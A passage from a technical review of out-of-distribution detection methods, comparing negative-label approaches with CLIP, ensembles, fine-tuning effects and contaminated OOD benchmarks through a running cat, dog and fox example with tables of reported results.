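| "Violin", "glacier", "algebra" | 0.9997 | 0.99999 |
| 10,000 unrelated words | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| "Puppy" | 0.76 | 0.27 |

Adding "coyote" instead of "fox" lowers the fox photograph's score almost as much. Three unrelated words have little effect. Ten thousand lower the score to 0.48, but only because the photograph's similarity to the known labels is low. If every unrelated word has the same similarity to every photograph, the second sum is a constant, and the score ranks photographs exactly as the energy of the known labels does. A blurred cat with similarities of 0.24 and 0.22 would then get the same score as the fox. Unrelated words add information only when the unknown image resembles some of them, which is much more likely for far-OOD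 images than for near-OOD ones.

The last row shows why NegLabel avoids close words. "Puppy" is also close to "dog", and as a negative label it would make the detector reject dogs. Both words are near "dog" in the text encoder's space, but a puppy is a dog and a fox isn't. Distance between words can't express that difference. (WordNet itself can, since it records that one thing is a kind of another, and a person could simply read through the words closest to the labels.)

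The rule is less strict than it sounds when there are a thousand labels. As Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025) explain in *ClusterMine*, NegLabel measures a word's closeness to the labels by a 95th percentile instead of by the nearest label, so a word can be very similar to up to 50 of the thousand labels and still count as dissimilar. "Fox" is therefore more likely to be kept on ImageNet than on a task with two classes.

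In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, NegLabel improved on MCM much more for far-OOD images than for near-OOD ones. NegLabel lowered FPR95 from 69% to 24% on far-OOD sets and from 79% to 69% on near-OOD sets.

### Better ways to choose the words

Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, start from the fact that any vocabulary mixes words that fit a known class with words that don't. If a share ρ of the words fit, the distribution of the whole vocabulary Q is a mixture of the two kinds, and the distribution of true negatives follows by subtraction:

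$$Q = \rho\,P^{+} + (1-\rho)\,P^{-} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P^{-} = \frac{Q - \rho\,P^{+}}{1-\rho}$$

They draw 12,000 words from the densest parts of the vocabulary, whether or not those words are close to the labels. To imitate words that fit a known class, they add a little noise to the label vectors. Let A be the sum of e^{s/τ} over the known labels, W its average over the sampled words and V its average over the noisy labels. The debiased score with m words is

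$$S = \frac{A}{A + m\,\dfrac{W - \rho V}{1-\rho}}$$

The subtraction may have less effect than the theory predicts. Because the noise is so small, V is close to A/K. If we divide the fraction through by A, the correction only subtracts a constant from W/A, so the order of the photographs barely changes. Choosing typical words instead of distant ones probably accounts for more of the gain.

Debiased mining reduced average FPR95 from 25.4% to 22.4% on the same four sets that Ming and colleagues used. None of the four is a near-OOD set, so these results don't show whether it helps with near-OOD inputs such as foxes.

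Peng and colleagues also changed the vocabulary, which mattered far more than the change in method. NegLabel's FPR95 on iNaturalist rose from 1.9% with WordNet to 65.4% with a list of common English words. The iNaturalist images in this benchmark show plants, and WordNet has many botanical names. NegLabel's nearly perfect result depends on those names, so someone whose unknown inputs come from a field that WordNet covers badly shouldn't expect the same.

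### Letting images choose the words

Xu and colleagues object to comparing words with words, because CLIP was trained only to compare images with text. In their example, a picture of a triceratops matches "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, better than it matches its own label. The two words have little in common, so a rule based on text alone would accept "Amauropelta" as a negative label, and the detector would then reject the picture.

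Their method, InterNeg, averages the features of 16 training images for each class, written μ_k. It keeps a word w only if the word fits every class average worse than that class's own label does:

$$1 - \cos(e_w, \mu_k) > 1 - \cos(e_k, \mu_k) \qquad \text{for every } k$$

This test can separate "puppy" from "fox". "Puppy" fails if it fits the average dog photograph at least as well as "dog" does, while "fox" passes because it fits worse. InterNeg then ranks the passing words by their total distance from all the class averages and keeps the top 2,000, which again favours distant words. On the four far sets, this selection alone lowered FPR95 only from 25.4% to 24.1%.

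Most of InterNeg's improvement comes from a second part that learns during use. When an image gets a very low score, InterNeg searches for an artificial word whose text vector matches the image, and adds the word to the negative labels if it passes the same test. With this part, FPR95 on the four sets fell to 14.0%. An earlier method, AdaNeg, also learns from incoming images, but stores their features without turning them into text.

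Learning from unlabelled uploads has an obvious danger. If a badly lit dog gets a low score, the method may learn a "word" for badly lit dogs and then reject the next one. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *TINS*, address this by penalising similarity to the known classes while they fit the artificial word. For an image with features z, they minimise

$$L = 1 - \cos(t, z) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(1 + \cos(t, \mu_k)\right)$$

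where t is the word's text vector. They also score with groups of negative labels and average within each group, so that a growing list doesn't automatically lower every image's score. Without these safeguards, learning during use was worse than not learning at all, with an FPR95 of 44% on the four sets. With them it was 6.7%.

*ClusterMine* does not need the label names. It groups the training images into 4,000 clusters, finds the best-fitting WordNet word for each image, and picks a word for each cluster by a vote among its images. The picked words become the known labels, and all the others become negative labels, however close they are to the known ones. On the pet-photo task, "puppy" would probably be picked for a cluster and count as known, while "fox" would not be picked and would count as negative.

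The table compares the methods on ImageNet-1K, using CLIP's ViT-B. The near-OOD sets are SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, textures and the web photographs of OpenImage-O.

| Method | Near AUROC | Near FPR95 | Far AUROC | Far FPR95 | Images it uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 60.1% | 79.0% | 84.8% | 68.5% | None |
| NegLabel | 75.2% | 69.5% | 94.9% | 23.7% | None |
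| AdaNeg | 76.7% | 67.5% | 96.4% | 17.3% | Earlier test images |
| InterNeg | 82.2% | 65.4% | 96.7% | 17.0% | 16 per class, earlier test images |
| *TINS* | 82.7% | 57.9% | 96.9% | 13.0% | 16 per class, earlier test images |
| *ClusterMine* | 80.3% | 61.3% | 89.6% | 38.8% | Unlabelled training images |

Far-OOD results are now good, but even *TINS* accepts more than half of the near-OOD images. *ClusterMine* beats AdaNeg on the near sets and does much worse on the far ones. One would expect this pattern from keeping the close words, though the two methods also differ in other ways. When Adaloglou and colleagues removed the closest words step by step, AUROC fell.

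Results with a much larger CLIP model, ViT-H, raise a further doubt about NegLabel. Averaged over six OOD sets, MCM had an AUROC of 92.5%, and *ClusterMine* had 94.6%. NegLabel had 89.3% with 10,000 negative labels and 92.3% with 40,000. NegLabel still beat MCM on iNaturalist, but on ImageNet-OOD it reached only 83%, against 90% for MCM. So a word list that helps a small CLIP model may hurt a large one, whose similarities to the known labels are already more reliable.

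In AdaNeg, InterNeg and *TINS*, the decision on each photograph depends on the photographs before it. Like retraining on detected outliers, using earlier photographs can't help with the first fox or with kinds of picture that the detector confidently accepts. Xu and colleagues varied the ratio of known to unknown images from 1:100 to 1,000:1, and InterNeg stayed ahead of AdaNeg throughout. But the mixes with the smallest share of unknown images contained only ten of them, too few for a precise estimate.

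Another risk is that what people upload may change. Yang and colleagues ran their detector on the four far sets in sequence without resetting what it had learned. Average FPR95 was 14.1%, and 9.6% when the method occasionally brought back some of the words it had discarded.

### Combining text and training images

A zero-shot classifier uses the class names but no training images from the task, while a trained one uses the images but not the names. Ming and colleagues use Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background often gives away the kind of bird, to show how training can hurt detection. Their unknown images had the same backgrounds but no birds, for instance a boat on water. A trained CLIP classifier using MSP had an FPR95 of 40%, against 6% for zero-shot MCM, evidently because the trained classifier had learned to rely on the background.

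*COOkeD* (2025) is an ensemble of three classifiers for the same K labels: zero-shot CLIP, a linear probe on CLIP's image features, and a separate network trained end to end on the task. The simplest way to combine such classifiers is to average their probabilities and use the largest average as the score. If they favor different labels, as they might for the fox, the score is lower than if they had favored the same label with equal confidence.

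| Classifier | "Cat" | "Dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Probe on CLIP features | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Task-trained network | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Two of the three are fairly confident, but the average is close to an even split, so a threshold can reject the fox. On an ordinary cat, all three would agree and the average would stay high. Averaging can also correct mistakes on images of known classes.

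The ensemble depends on the classifiers making different mistakes. None of them has an output for "neither", so if all three classify the fox as a dog with high confidence, their average confidence is also high. Zero-shot CLIP and the probe also share an image encoder, so an image that the encoder represents badly is likely to cause errors in both. Sharing the encoder does reduce computation, because each photograph needs only one pass through CLIP and one through the task-trained network.

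### Models that name what they see

All these methods need words prepared independently of the image being tested. A large multimodal model, which takes an image and writes text, can answer the question "What animal is this?" If the answer is "a red fox", the site can reject the photograph even if nobody put foxes on a list.

An early version of this idea, ZOC, trained a text generator on top of CLIP's image encoder to propose extra labels for each image. It did badly on large tasks. Xu and colleagues list an average FPR95 of 85% for it on ImageNet-1K and the four far sets, against 44% for MCM. The generator was tiny by today's standards, so this result is weak evidence about current multimodal models. Ming and colleagues raised the more lasting objection that the generated names aren't guaranteed to differ from the known labels.

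A free answer still has to be matched to the K labels. "Husky", "puppy" and "Canis familiaris" all have to count as "dog", and "fox" must not. Comparing text vectors would bring back the problem with "puppy" and "fox". A language model can probably answer "Is a fox a kind of dog?" correctly, but an answer such as "canine" or "a small furry animal in the snow" may be true and still too vague to show whether the object belongs to one of the K classes. When a picture contains several objects, the model describing it may name the sofa and leave out the cat.

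The site could instead show the model the labels and add "none of these". That avoids the matching step, but the model may favour the options it is given. Either way, the output is a decision rather than a score. To get a score to threshold, the owner could ask the model ten times and count how often the answer fits a known label, or use the probability the model assigns to its answer. Both add to the compute required, which is already far more than a dot product with a stored list of words needs.

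EOE is a compromise that takes less computation. It asks a language model once, in advance, to name things that could be confused with the known classes, and then uses those names as negative labels. Xu and colleagues report an FPR95 of 30% for EOE on the four far sets, somewhat worse than NegLabel's 25%. These sets hardly test EOE's main attraction, which is that a language model asked about dogs will readily suggest wolves and foxes but leave out puppies.

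### When words describe the classes badly

Every method in this section except *ClusterMine* relies on the class names to describe the known images. Names like "cat" and "dog" do this very well, but a factory's defect codes don't, and neither do the names of two skin lesions that differ in ways web captions rarely mention. Some names, such as "crane", are also ambiguous, and CLIP can't determine from the name alone whether the task is about birds or building sites.

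A detector can get strong results on specialised classes without being able to tell them from similar unknown ones. When Ming and colleagues tested MCM with 196 models of car as the known classes, its FPR95 was below 0.1%. But the unknown images were plants, scenes and textures, so the detector only had to separate cars from things that weren't cars. Telling a new model of car from the 196 known ones would depend on whether CLIP connects each model's name with its appearance.

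Adaloglou and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of missing words. They replaced WordNet with a vocabulary of about 270,000 words that lacked many of ImageNet's class names. *ClusterMine*'s average AUROC fell from 94.6% to 92.9%, and adding the missing names raised it to 94.1%. The loss is small, probably because ordinary objects, unlike defect codes, have many near-synonyms that can replace a missing name.

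A few labelled images are enough to check whether the class names match their images. The owner can average the image features of each class and see which label text is closest to each average. If the average for "type B scratch" is closer to "type A scratch" than to its own label, zero-shot classification will fail on the known classes as well. InterNeg's filter would also work less well, because when a label fits its own images badly, many unrelated words fit them just as well, and the filter removes those words.

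In such a task, a known defect like a scratch may be hard to put into words, so it makes more sense to describe the known classes with images, using a probe or a distance score. Words are still useful for unknown inputs that have ordinary names, such as "a hand", "an empty conveyor belt" or "a blurred photo". The raw similarities to those texts aren't on the same scale as a probe's logits, so the owner would have to set a separate threshold for the similarities on held-out images of known defects. Prompt tuning, which replaces the words of a label with vectors learned from images, is another option when class names describe the classes poorly.

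## Should the feature extractor be fine-tuned on the task?

Prompt tuning adapts CLIP's labels without changing its image features. The owner of the pet-photo site could also fine-tune the image encoder by continuing its training on labelled cats and dogs. People usually do this to improve accuracy. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning a base-sized DINOv2 model on ImageNet-1K raised its accuracy from 81.7% to 86.0%. Whether fine-tuning also improves rejection depends on how it changes the features of foxes, which are absent from the training set.

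### What each method changes

The numbers below are for two classes and a base-sized transformer with 768 features. The prompt-tuning row assumes four learned vectors of 512 numbers each.

| Method | What training adjusts | Numbers trained | Do the image features change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A weight vector and a bias for each class | 1,538 | No |
| Prompt tuning | Vectors that replace "a photo of a" in the label texts | 2,048 | No |
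| Adapter | A small network on top of the encoder or between its layers | About 100,000 | Yes |
| Low-rank tuning | A small correction to each chosen weight matrix | 12,288 per matrix | Yes |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight in the encoder and the classifier | About 86 million | Yes |

Low-rank tuning freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If W is 768 × 768, it has 589,824 entries. If B is 768 × 8 and A is 8 × 768, training fits only 12,288 numbers.

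A linear probe and prompt tuning change only the scores that use the class vectors, such as the maximum softmax probability (MSP). They can't change a nearest-neighbour or Mahalanobis score computed from the image features. The other three methods change both kinds of score, and the owner has to recompute the stored training features after tuning.

### What can happen to the fox

Fine-tuning could help or hurt out-of-distribution detection. It should pull each known class into a tighter cluster, which leaves more empty space where an input from an unknown class, such as a fox, would stand out. But if dogs are a known class and foxes are not, the loss doesn't penalize giving them similar features, so training may erase the distinction between them.

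The earlier example of the feature that responds to grass shows how both can happen. Cats and dogs vary so much along this feature that the fox's squared Mahalanobis distance is only 1. The detector accepts anything below 7.8, so it accepts the fox.

| Effect of fine-tuning on the second feature | Spread of cats and dogs | Fox's distance from the cats | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
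| None | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| The known classes tighten more than the fox moves | 0.5 | 1.5 | 9 |
| Everything shrinks equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The fox moves to the centre of the cats | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The detector rejects the fox only in the second row. Shrinking all distances equally doesn't help, because Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance. Fine-tuning has to reduce the spread of cats and dogs by a larger factor than it reduces the fox's distance, and it affects the fox's distance only as a side effect.

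Training fewer weights doesn't guarantee that the encoder will still separate foxes from dogs. Suppose W is the encoder's last matrix and the unit vector v is the direction in its output that separates the two. Adding the rank-one correction −vvᵀW to W removes that direction completely. Low-rank tuning could therefore remove the distinction with a single pair of vectors, although it won't necessarily do so. The studies below didn't test low-rank tuning, so how often this happens in practice is an open question.

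### Near, far and redrawn images

*Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi, 2024) presents a benchmark for comparing detection with and without fine-tuning. In the main tests, the researchers randomly split the classes of a single dataset into known and unknown halves, using datasets of textures, aerial photographs, scenes, car models and everyday objects. They repeated each split three times. The everyday objects come in six visual styles, such as photographs and clip art. In a second set of tests, the training images covered five styles and all the test images were in the sixth.

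They also ran the usual far-OOD test, with ImageNet-1K as the task and plants, scenes and textures as the unknown images. The table shows AUROCs for a large DINOv2 model.

| Unknown images | Untuned | Fully fine-tuned | Average of the two models' weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes from the same dataset | 79.8% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| New classes, with all test images in a new style | 71.3% | 74.8% | 78.6% |
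| Other datasets, ImageNet-1K as the task | 92.5% | 90.4% | Not tested |

The scores in the first two rows are based on nearest neighbours. In the last row, the untuned model uses the distance from the nearest class mean, and the fine-tuned figure is the best among several scores. Fine-tuning helped by almost nine points when the unknown classes came from the same dataset as the known ones, and hurt slightly when they came from other datasets. The loss on those other datasets was larger in FPR95, which was 31.6% without tuning and 41.6% for the best fine-tuned detector. But BiT, a large convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, performed almost equally well on them with and without fine-tuning.

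For a new style, fine-tuning raised AUROC by 3.5 points but worsened FPR95 from 80.8% to 83.2%. Cappio Borlino and colleagues explain that the tuned network represents unknown objects with features tailored to the known ones. The scores of typical known and unknown images move further apart, but the full ranges overlap more, and FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring known images. Zero-shot CLIP did best in this test, with an AUROC of 81.7%. It compares images with class names, so the style of the training images doesn't affect it.

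The last column uses a method called WiSE-FT, which takes the average of each weight before and after fine-tuning:

$$\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_{\text{pretrained}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

Averaging requires no further training and produces a single network, so running it takes no extra compute. But for smaller transformers pretrained only on ImageNet-1K, the averaged network did considerably worse than the fine-tuned one.

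Zhao and colleagues ran a similar far-OOD comparison with the base-sized DINOv2 and reported FPR95 for each set.

| Score | Model | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | Untuned | 3.0% | 36.0% | 42.8% | 35.3% | 29.3% |
| kNN | Fine-tuned | 5.7% | 36.4% | 43.3% | 28.0% | 28.3% |
| MSP | Untuned | 9.1% | 49.5% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 40.9% |
| MSP | Fine-tuned | 25.0% | 53.7% | 57.1% | 48.8% | 46.1% |

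Zhao and colleagues conclude that plain fine-tuning degrades detection, because the kNN results got worse on three of the four sets. But two of those losses are under half a point, and the gain on textures makes the average slightly better, so the kNN results are closer to a tie. The MSP results support their conclusion better, since the average worsened by about five points and the share of iNaturalist images accepted nearly tripled. A distance score seems to degrade less under fine-tuning than the classifier's own confidence does.

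They also tested the untuned model on ImageNet-O and NINCO, two sets meant to be harder, and report an average FPR95 of only 8.9%. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 29% on the easier sets, or with the much higher error rates that others report on NINCO, so it needs independent replication.

### New topics and new kinds of text

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, found the same division in language models, with much larger differences. They computed Mahalanobis and kNN scores from RoBERTa's features before and after fine-tuning. The table shows FPR95.

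| Known texts | Other texts | Mahalanobis, untuned | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | kNN, untuned | kNN, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs for a reasoning task | 0% | 28.5% | 0% | 41.0% |
| Newsgroup posts | News items | 0% | 23.4% | 0% | 33.9% |
| Long film reviews | Sentences from film reviews | 0.4% | 61.8% | 21.0% | 74.1% |
| News items on some topics | News items on other topics | 93.9% | 46.7% | 84.5% | 46.5% |

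The untuned features separate newsgroup posts from other kinds of text almost perfectly. In Uppaal and colleagues' plots of these features, each collection of texts formed its own cluster. Fine-tuning split the newsgroup cluster into one cluster per topic, and unfamiliar texts fell between them. As fine-tuning continued, accuracy improved but detection got worse, so Uppaal and colleagues suggest stopping early as a compromise.

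Untuned features work much less well for detecting new classes within the same domain. When the known and unknown texts were both news items, the untuned Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 55%, close to chance, and fine-tuning raised it to 88%. RoBERTa evidently represents the kind of text much more strongly than the topic, but the classifier has to distinguish topics.

Both collections of film reviews have the same two labels, positive and negative, so a sentiment classifier should accept the short sentences. Under the label rule, the 0.4% means that the untuned detector rejects nearly all of these valid inputs. Fine-tuning made the detector less sensitive to the kind of text, which a user of a sentiment classifier would want.

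Newer language models may need less fine-tuning to detect unfamiliar topics. Barkley and colleagues' untuned detector was much better at identifying virtual-assistant requests as unfamiliar when it used Qwen3-4B than when it used BERT. They didn't fine-tune either model, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning would still help Qwen3-4B.

### The learning rate and the score

Fine-tuning can be done in different ways. In *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, Müller and Hein (2024) compared 296 vision transformers that differed in their pretraining data and training settings, with ImageNet-1K as the task. The OOD images were NINCO's hand-checked photographs and synthetic images, such as noise, that any detector should reject. The FPR95s below are for one network pretrained with ImageNet-21K labels.

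| Version | Accuracy | NINCO, Mahalanobis | Synthetic, Mahalanobis | NINCO, maximum logit | Synthetic, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | – | 41.9% | 71.5% | – | – |
| Fine-tuned, learning rate 0.01 | 84.5% | 31.9% | 0.0% | 46.5% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned, learning rate 0.03 | 83.9% | 34.1% | 48.1% | 46.7% | 0.1% |

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Tripling it barely affected accuracy or the maximum logit, but the Mahalanobis detector went from rejecting all the synthetic images to accepting almost half. Testing only accuracy and near-OOD photographs would not have revealed this change.

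Fine-tuning at either rate also improved the Mahalanobis score on NINCO for all 27 base-sized networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K. At the higher rate, however, every network still accepted more than a quarter of the synthetic images, and four accepted more than before fine-tuning. The lower rate was reliable only for networks pretrained with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Müller and Hein suggest that this penalty organises the features in a way that Mahalanobis distance can use, and that fine-tuning in small steps preserves this organisation.

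These results show that leaving features untuned is not always best for far-OOD inputs. The untuned networks were poor at recognising noise, and careful fine-tuning fixed that. DINOv2 and RoBERTa detected far-OOD inputs well without fine-tuning, but they were pretrained without labels and tested on real photographs and texts rather than noise.

The best detection score also depended on the pretraining. After fine-tuning, networks pretrained with CLIP often had a Mahalanobis FPR95 above 90% on NINCO, and the maximum logit worked best for them. Nearest-neighbour and cosine scores failed too, so scaling the features to length one didn't solve the problem.

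Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured how much training choices in general affect OOD detection. They took 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet in different ways and tested 21 detectors on eight OOD sets. The kind of OOD input explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The combination of network and detector explained another 21%, far more than the network or the detector did alone. Changing the training recipe can therefore change which detector is best.

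ReAct, for example, caps unusually large feature values and did nearly its best on the network trained with the original recipe. Newer recipes often blend pairs of training images or soften the labels, which compresses the features and changes the values that ReAct relies on. GRAM, which compares statistics from several layers, lost only 1.7 points on average when the recipe changed. Krumpl and colleagues recommend scores like GRAM, or distances like kNN, for networks with heavily modified training. They trained their networks from scratch rather than starting from a foundation model, so their rankings may not transfer, but fine-tuning involves many of the same choices.

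Their results also help explain why better accuracy sometimes improves detection. MSP separated correctly classified images from OOD images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but misclassified images with only 67.7%. For kNN, the figures were 89.1% and 84.0%. If fine-tuning corrected another 4% of the images and changed nothing else, those images would gain 23 points each under MSP, raising the overall AUROC by about 0.9 points. With kNN, the overall gain would be only 0.2 points. Average detection declined slightly once accuracy passed that of the original recipe, so the harm to the features can outweigh this small gain.

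### A mixture of feature experts

Zhao and colleagues attribute the problem with plain fine-tuning to the number of classes. Separating a thousand classes requires complicated boundaries, and fitting these with limited data can make the features less general. To address this, they divide the task among several copies of the encoder's last block, called experts.

1. Average the features of each known class, and group similar classes with k-means. The groups start from the categories in WordNet.
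2. Replace the encoder's last block with one copy for each group.
3. Train a linear layer, the router, to predict an image's group from the features that enter the last block. It sends the image to a single expert.
4. Train each expert to tell the classes in its group apart, with one additional output for images from all the other groups.
5. At test time, score an image by its nearest neighbours in the features of the expert that the router chose.

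The additional output in step 4 is an "other" class. It needs no outside images because each group's known classes serve as outlier examples for the other groups. An expert on animals would learn "other" from vehicles and furniture, which are poor substitutes for an unknown animal such as a fox. But the score is based on distances between features, not on the "other" output, so the method can reject the fox even if the expert doesn't classify it as "other".

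The method combines this with a new way of blending training images. It blends a class less if DINOv2 already represents it well, because ordinary blending can blur the boundary around such a class. A penalty also stops the feature vectors from growing longer during training.

| DINOv2 with kNN | Average FPR95, four far-OOD sets |
|---|---|
| Untuned | 29.3% |
| New blending, without the length penalty | 30.4% |
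| New blending | 23.9% |
| Experts | 22.6% |
| Experts and new blending | 17.0% |

Without the penalty, training did slightly worse than no training at all (second row), which fits what Krumpl and colleagues found about blended images. Grouping the classes also helps without experts. MOS, an earlier method that groups the labels but keeps a single network, had an FPR95 of 26.4%. The experts therefore do help, but by less than the comparison with the untuned model suggests. The four sets contain mostly distant images, so we can't tell from them whether the experts would help with near-OOD inputs. The method also doesn't suit a task with only cats and dogs, which has too few classes to divide into groups.

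### Few images, or an unfamiliar task

Fine-tuning can help most when the frozen features barely represent the classes. On unfamiliar aircraft models, frozen CLIP features did far worse than networks trained on aircraft photographs. The methods differ in other ways, but no score can recover a distinction that the features lack. Skin lesions are another obvious candidate for tuning, since every frozen-feature score stayed below 60% on them.

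Such tasks often have few images, which makes it risky to adjust 86 million weights. The gains in the Torino benchmark are averages over five datasets, one with fewer than 3,000 training images, so fine-tuning doesn't always need a dataset as large as ImageNet. With only a few images per class, lighter methods are the more natural choice.

Ming and Li (2023), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?*, tested several of these on CLIP with 16 images per class. CoOp learns four vectors to put before each class name. CoCoOp adds a small network that adjusts those vectors for each image. Tip-Adapter stores the features of the training images and adds an image's similarity to them to its similarity s_k to the label text:

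$$\text{score}_k = s_k + \alpha\,\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} e^{-\beta(1-s_{k,d})}$$

Here s_{k,d} is the similarity to the d-th of the D training images of class k, and α and β are constants. Tip-Adapter needs no training, but its variant Tip-Adapter-F trains the stored features. The image encoder stays frozen in all of these methods. The table shows average FPR95 when the OOD images are plants, scenes and textures and the detector uses the highest class score.

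| Method | Caltech-101 (objects) | Food-101 (dishes) | Oxford-Pets (breeds) | Stanford Cars (models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 38.0% | 1.2% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Tip-Adapter | 13.9% | 0.7% | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| Tip-Adapter-F | 14.8% | 0.8% | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| CoOp | 8.4% | 0.4% | 0.11% | 0.02% |
| CoCoOp | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.08% | 0.02% |

Only Caltech-101 left much room for improvement. Its classes are the most varied, and the gain there is large for so little training. CoOp doesn't change the image features, so its gain comes from better class vectors. The choice of score may also explain part of the gap. Ming and Li found that maximum concept matching (MCM), which compares the best label with the others, was more consistent than the raw similarity used here.

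Oxford-Pets consists of cat and dog breeds, so it is almost the same as the pet-photo task. Error rates on it are close to zero with or without tuning because the OOD images are nothing like pets. A test with foxes and wolves as the OOD images would show whether prompt tuning helps with the inputs the owner is worried about.

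## How reliable are the detectors on hard tests and in use?

Fox and wolf photographs would be a good test for the pet-photo site only if none of them also showed a cat or a dog. Many published OOD sets do include images of known classes, which usually makes a detector look worse than it is. Others differ from the known images in style as well as content, and some researchers have tuned detectors on the same outliers they report results for. Both problems tend to make a detector look better than it is.

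### Known classes among the OOD images

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, examined 400 random images from each of eleven sets that researchers use as OOD data for ImageNet-1K. They left out unclear cases and counted the images that showed one of the thousand known classes. Here are the results for eight of the sets.

| OOD set | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
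| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes a whole class overlaps, as "hayfield" in Places does with "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases, the picture happens to include a known object, such as a plate beside a table knife.

Suppose a share c of an OOD set shows known classes, and the detector accepts a share a of those images. If F is its error rate on the real OOD images, the measured FPR95 is

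$$c\,a + (1-c)\,F$$

On Places, a detector that accepted 95% of the known-class images and no OOD images would score 0.595 × 0.95, or 57%.

Real detectors get a lower FPR95 on Places, partly by rejecting images they should accept. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tried 21 detection scores on EVA02-L, a large vision transformer, and the best had an FPR95 of 25.3% on Places. If about 60% of the Places images show known classes, that detector must have rejected more than half of those, and the test counted these rejections as successes. On the samples that Bitterwolf and colleagues had cleaned, the best FPR95 averaged 12.2% over the eleven sets, compared with 22.6% on the full versions.

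Known objects in test images can also make a better model look worse. One photograph shows a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, and accepted the picture. A weaker ResNet-50 guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and got credit for rejecting the picture. On Species, more than 85% of the images that one strong detector appeared to get wrong contained a known object.

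Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), the hand-checked near-OOD set used in several of the experiments above. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Results for individual classes show failures that an average would hide. Their best detector, Mahalanobis distance on a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, usually classified as sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, usually classified as bagels.

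In tests on simple artificial images, the same score accepted every all-black, all-white and all-grey image when used with a pretrained ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, but rejected all of them when used with the transformer. A covered or broken camera could easily produce such images.

### New classes or new styles?

Even a clean OOD set may come from a different website or camera than the known images, and a detector could use that difference to tell them apart. To remove this clue, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) took the images for *ImageNet-OOD* from ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet-1K. They removed every class that contains a known class or belongs to one, then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people could tell apart from the known ones and another six removing mislabelled images. The resulting set has 31,807 images from 637 classes.

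They also removed all living things, because WordNet's categories for them are inconsistent. It lists "herbivore" and "cattle", for example, without recording that cattle are herbivores. ImageNet-OOD therefore contains no foxes or wolves, so good results on it are only indirect evidence that a detector can reject them.

Yang and colleagues compared nine scores on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives average AUROCs for five of the scores. In the last column, the ID images are sketches of the known classes, and a detector should accept them.

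| Score | Photographs against OpenImage-O | Photographs against ImageNet-OOD | Sketches against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 41.0% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 39.9% |
| *ViM* | 88.9% | 79.8% | 31.8% |
| kNN | 76.0% | 59.3% | 26.3% |

The maximum logit improved on MSP by 3.3 points with OpenImage-O but by only 0.7 with ImageNet-OOD. *ViM* improved on MSP by 4.3 points with OpenImage-O but had no advantage with ImageNet-OOD. Every figure in the last column is below 50%, so the detectors tended to rate a sketch of a known object as more likely to be out-of-distribution than a photograph of an unknown one. MSP made this mistake least often.

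Another of their experiments used ResNet-50s with random weights, which had no known classes because they were untrained. Most detectors should perform at chance on such a network, and they did on ImageNet-OOD. But they consistently gave blurred images higher OOD scores than ordinary images, and noisy images lower ones. Some of the response to style evidently comes from the network's structure and the scoring formula rather than from training.

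Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness when they added corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes to the ID side of OpenOOD v1.5. On the near-OOD sets for ImageNet-1K, the AUROC of a ResNet-50 with MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other detectors also lost more than ten points. With or without the added images, a linear probe on DINOv2 did better than a transformer of the same size trained on ImageNet-1K. Zero-shot CLIP clearly beat that transformer only on far-OOD sets.

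### Tuning on the test outliers

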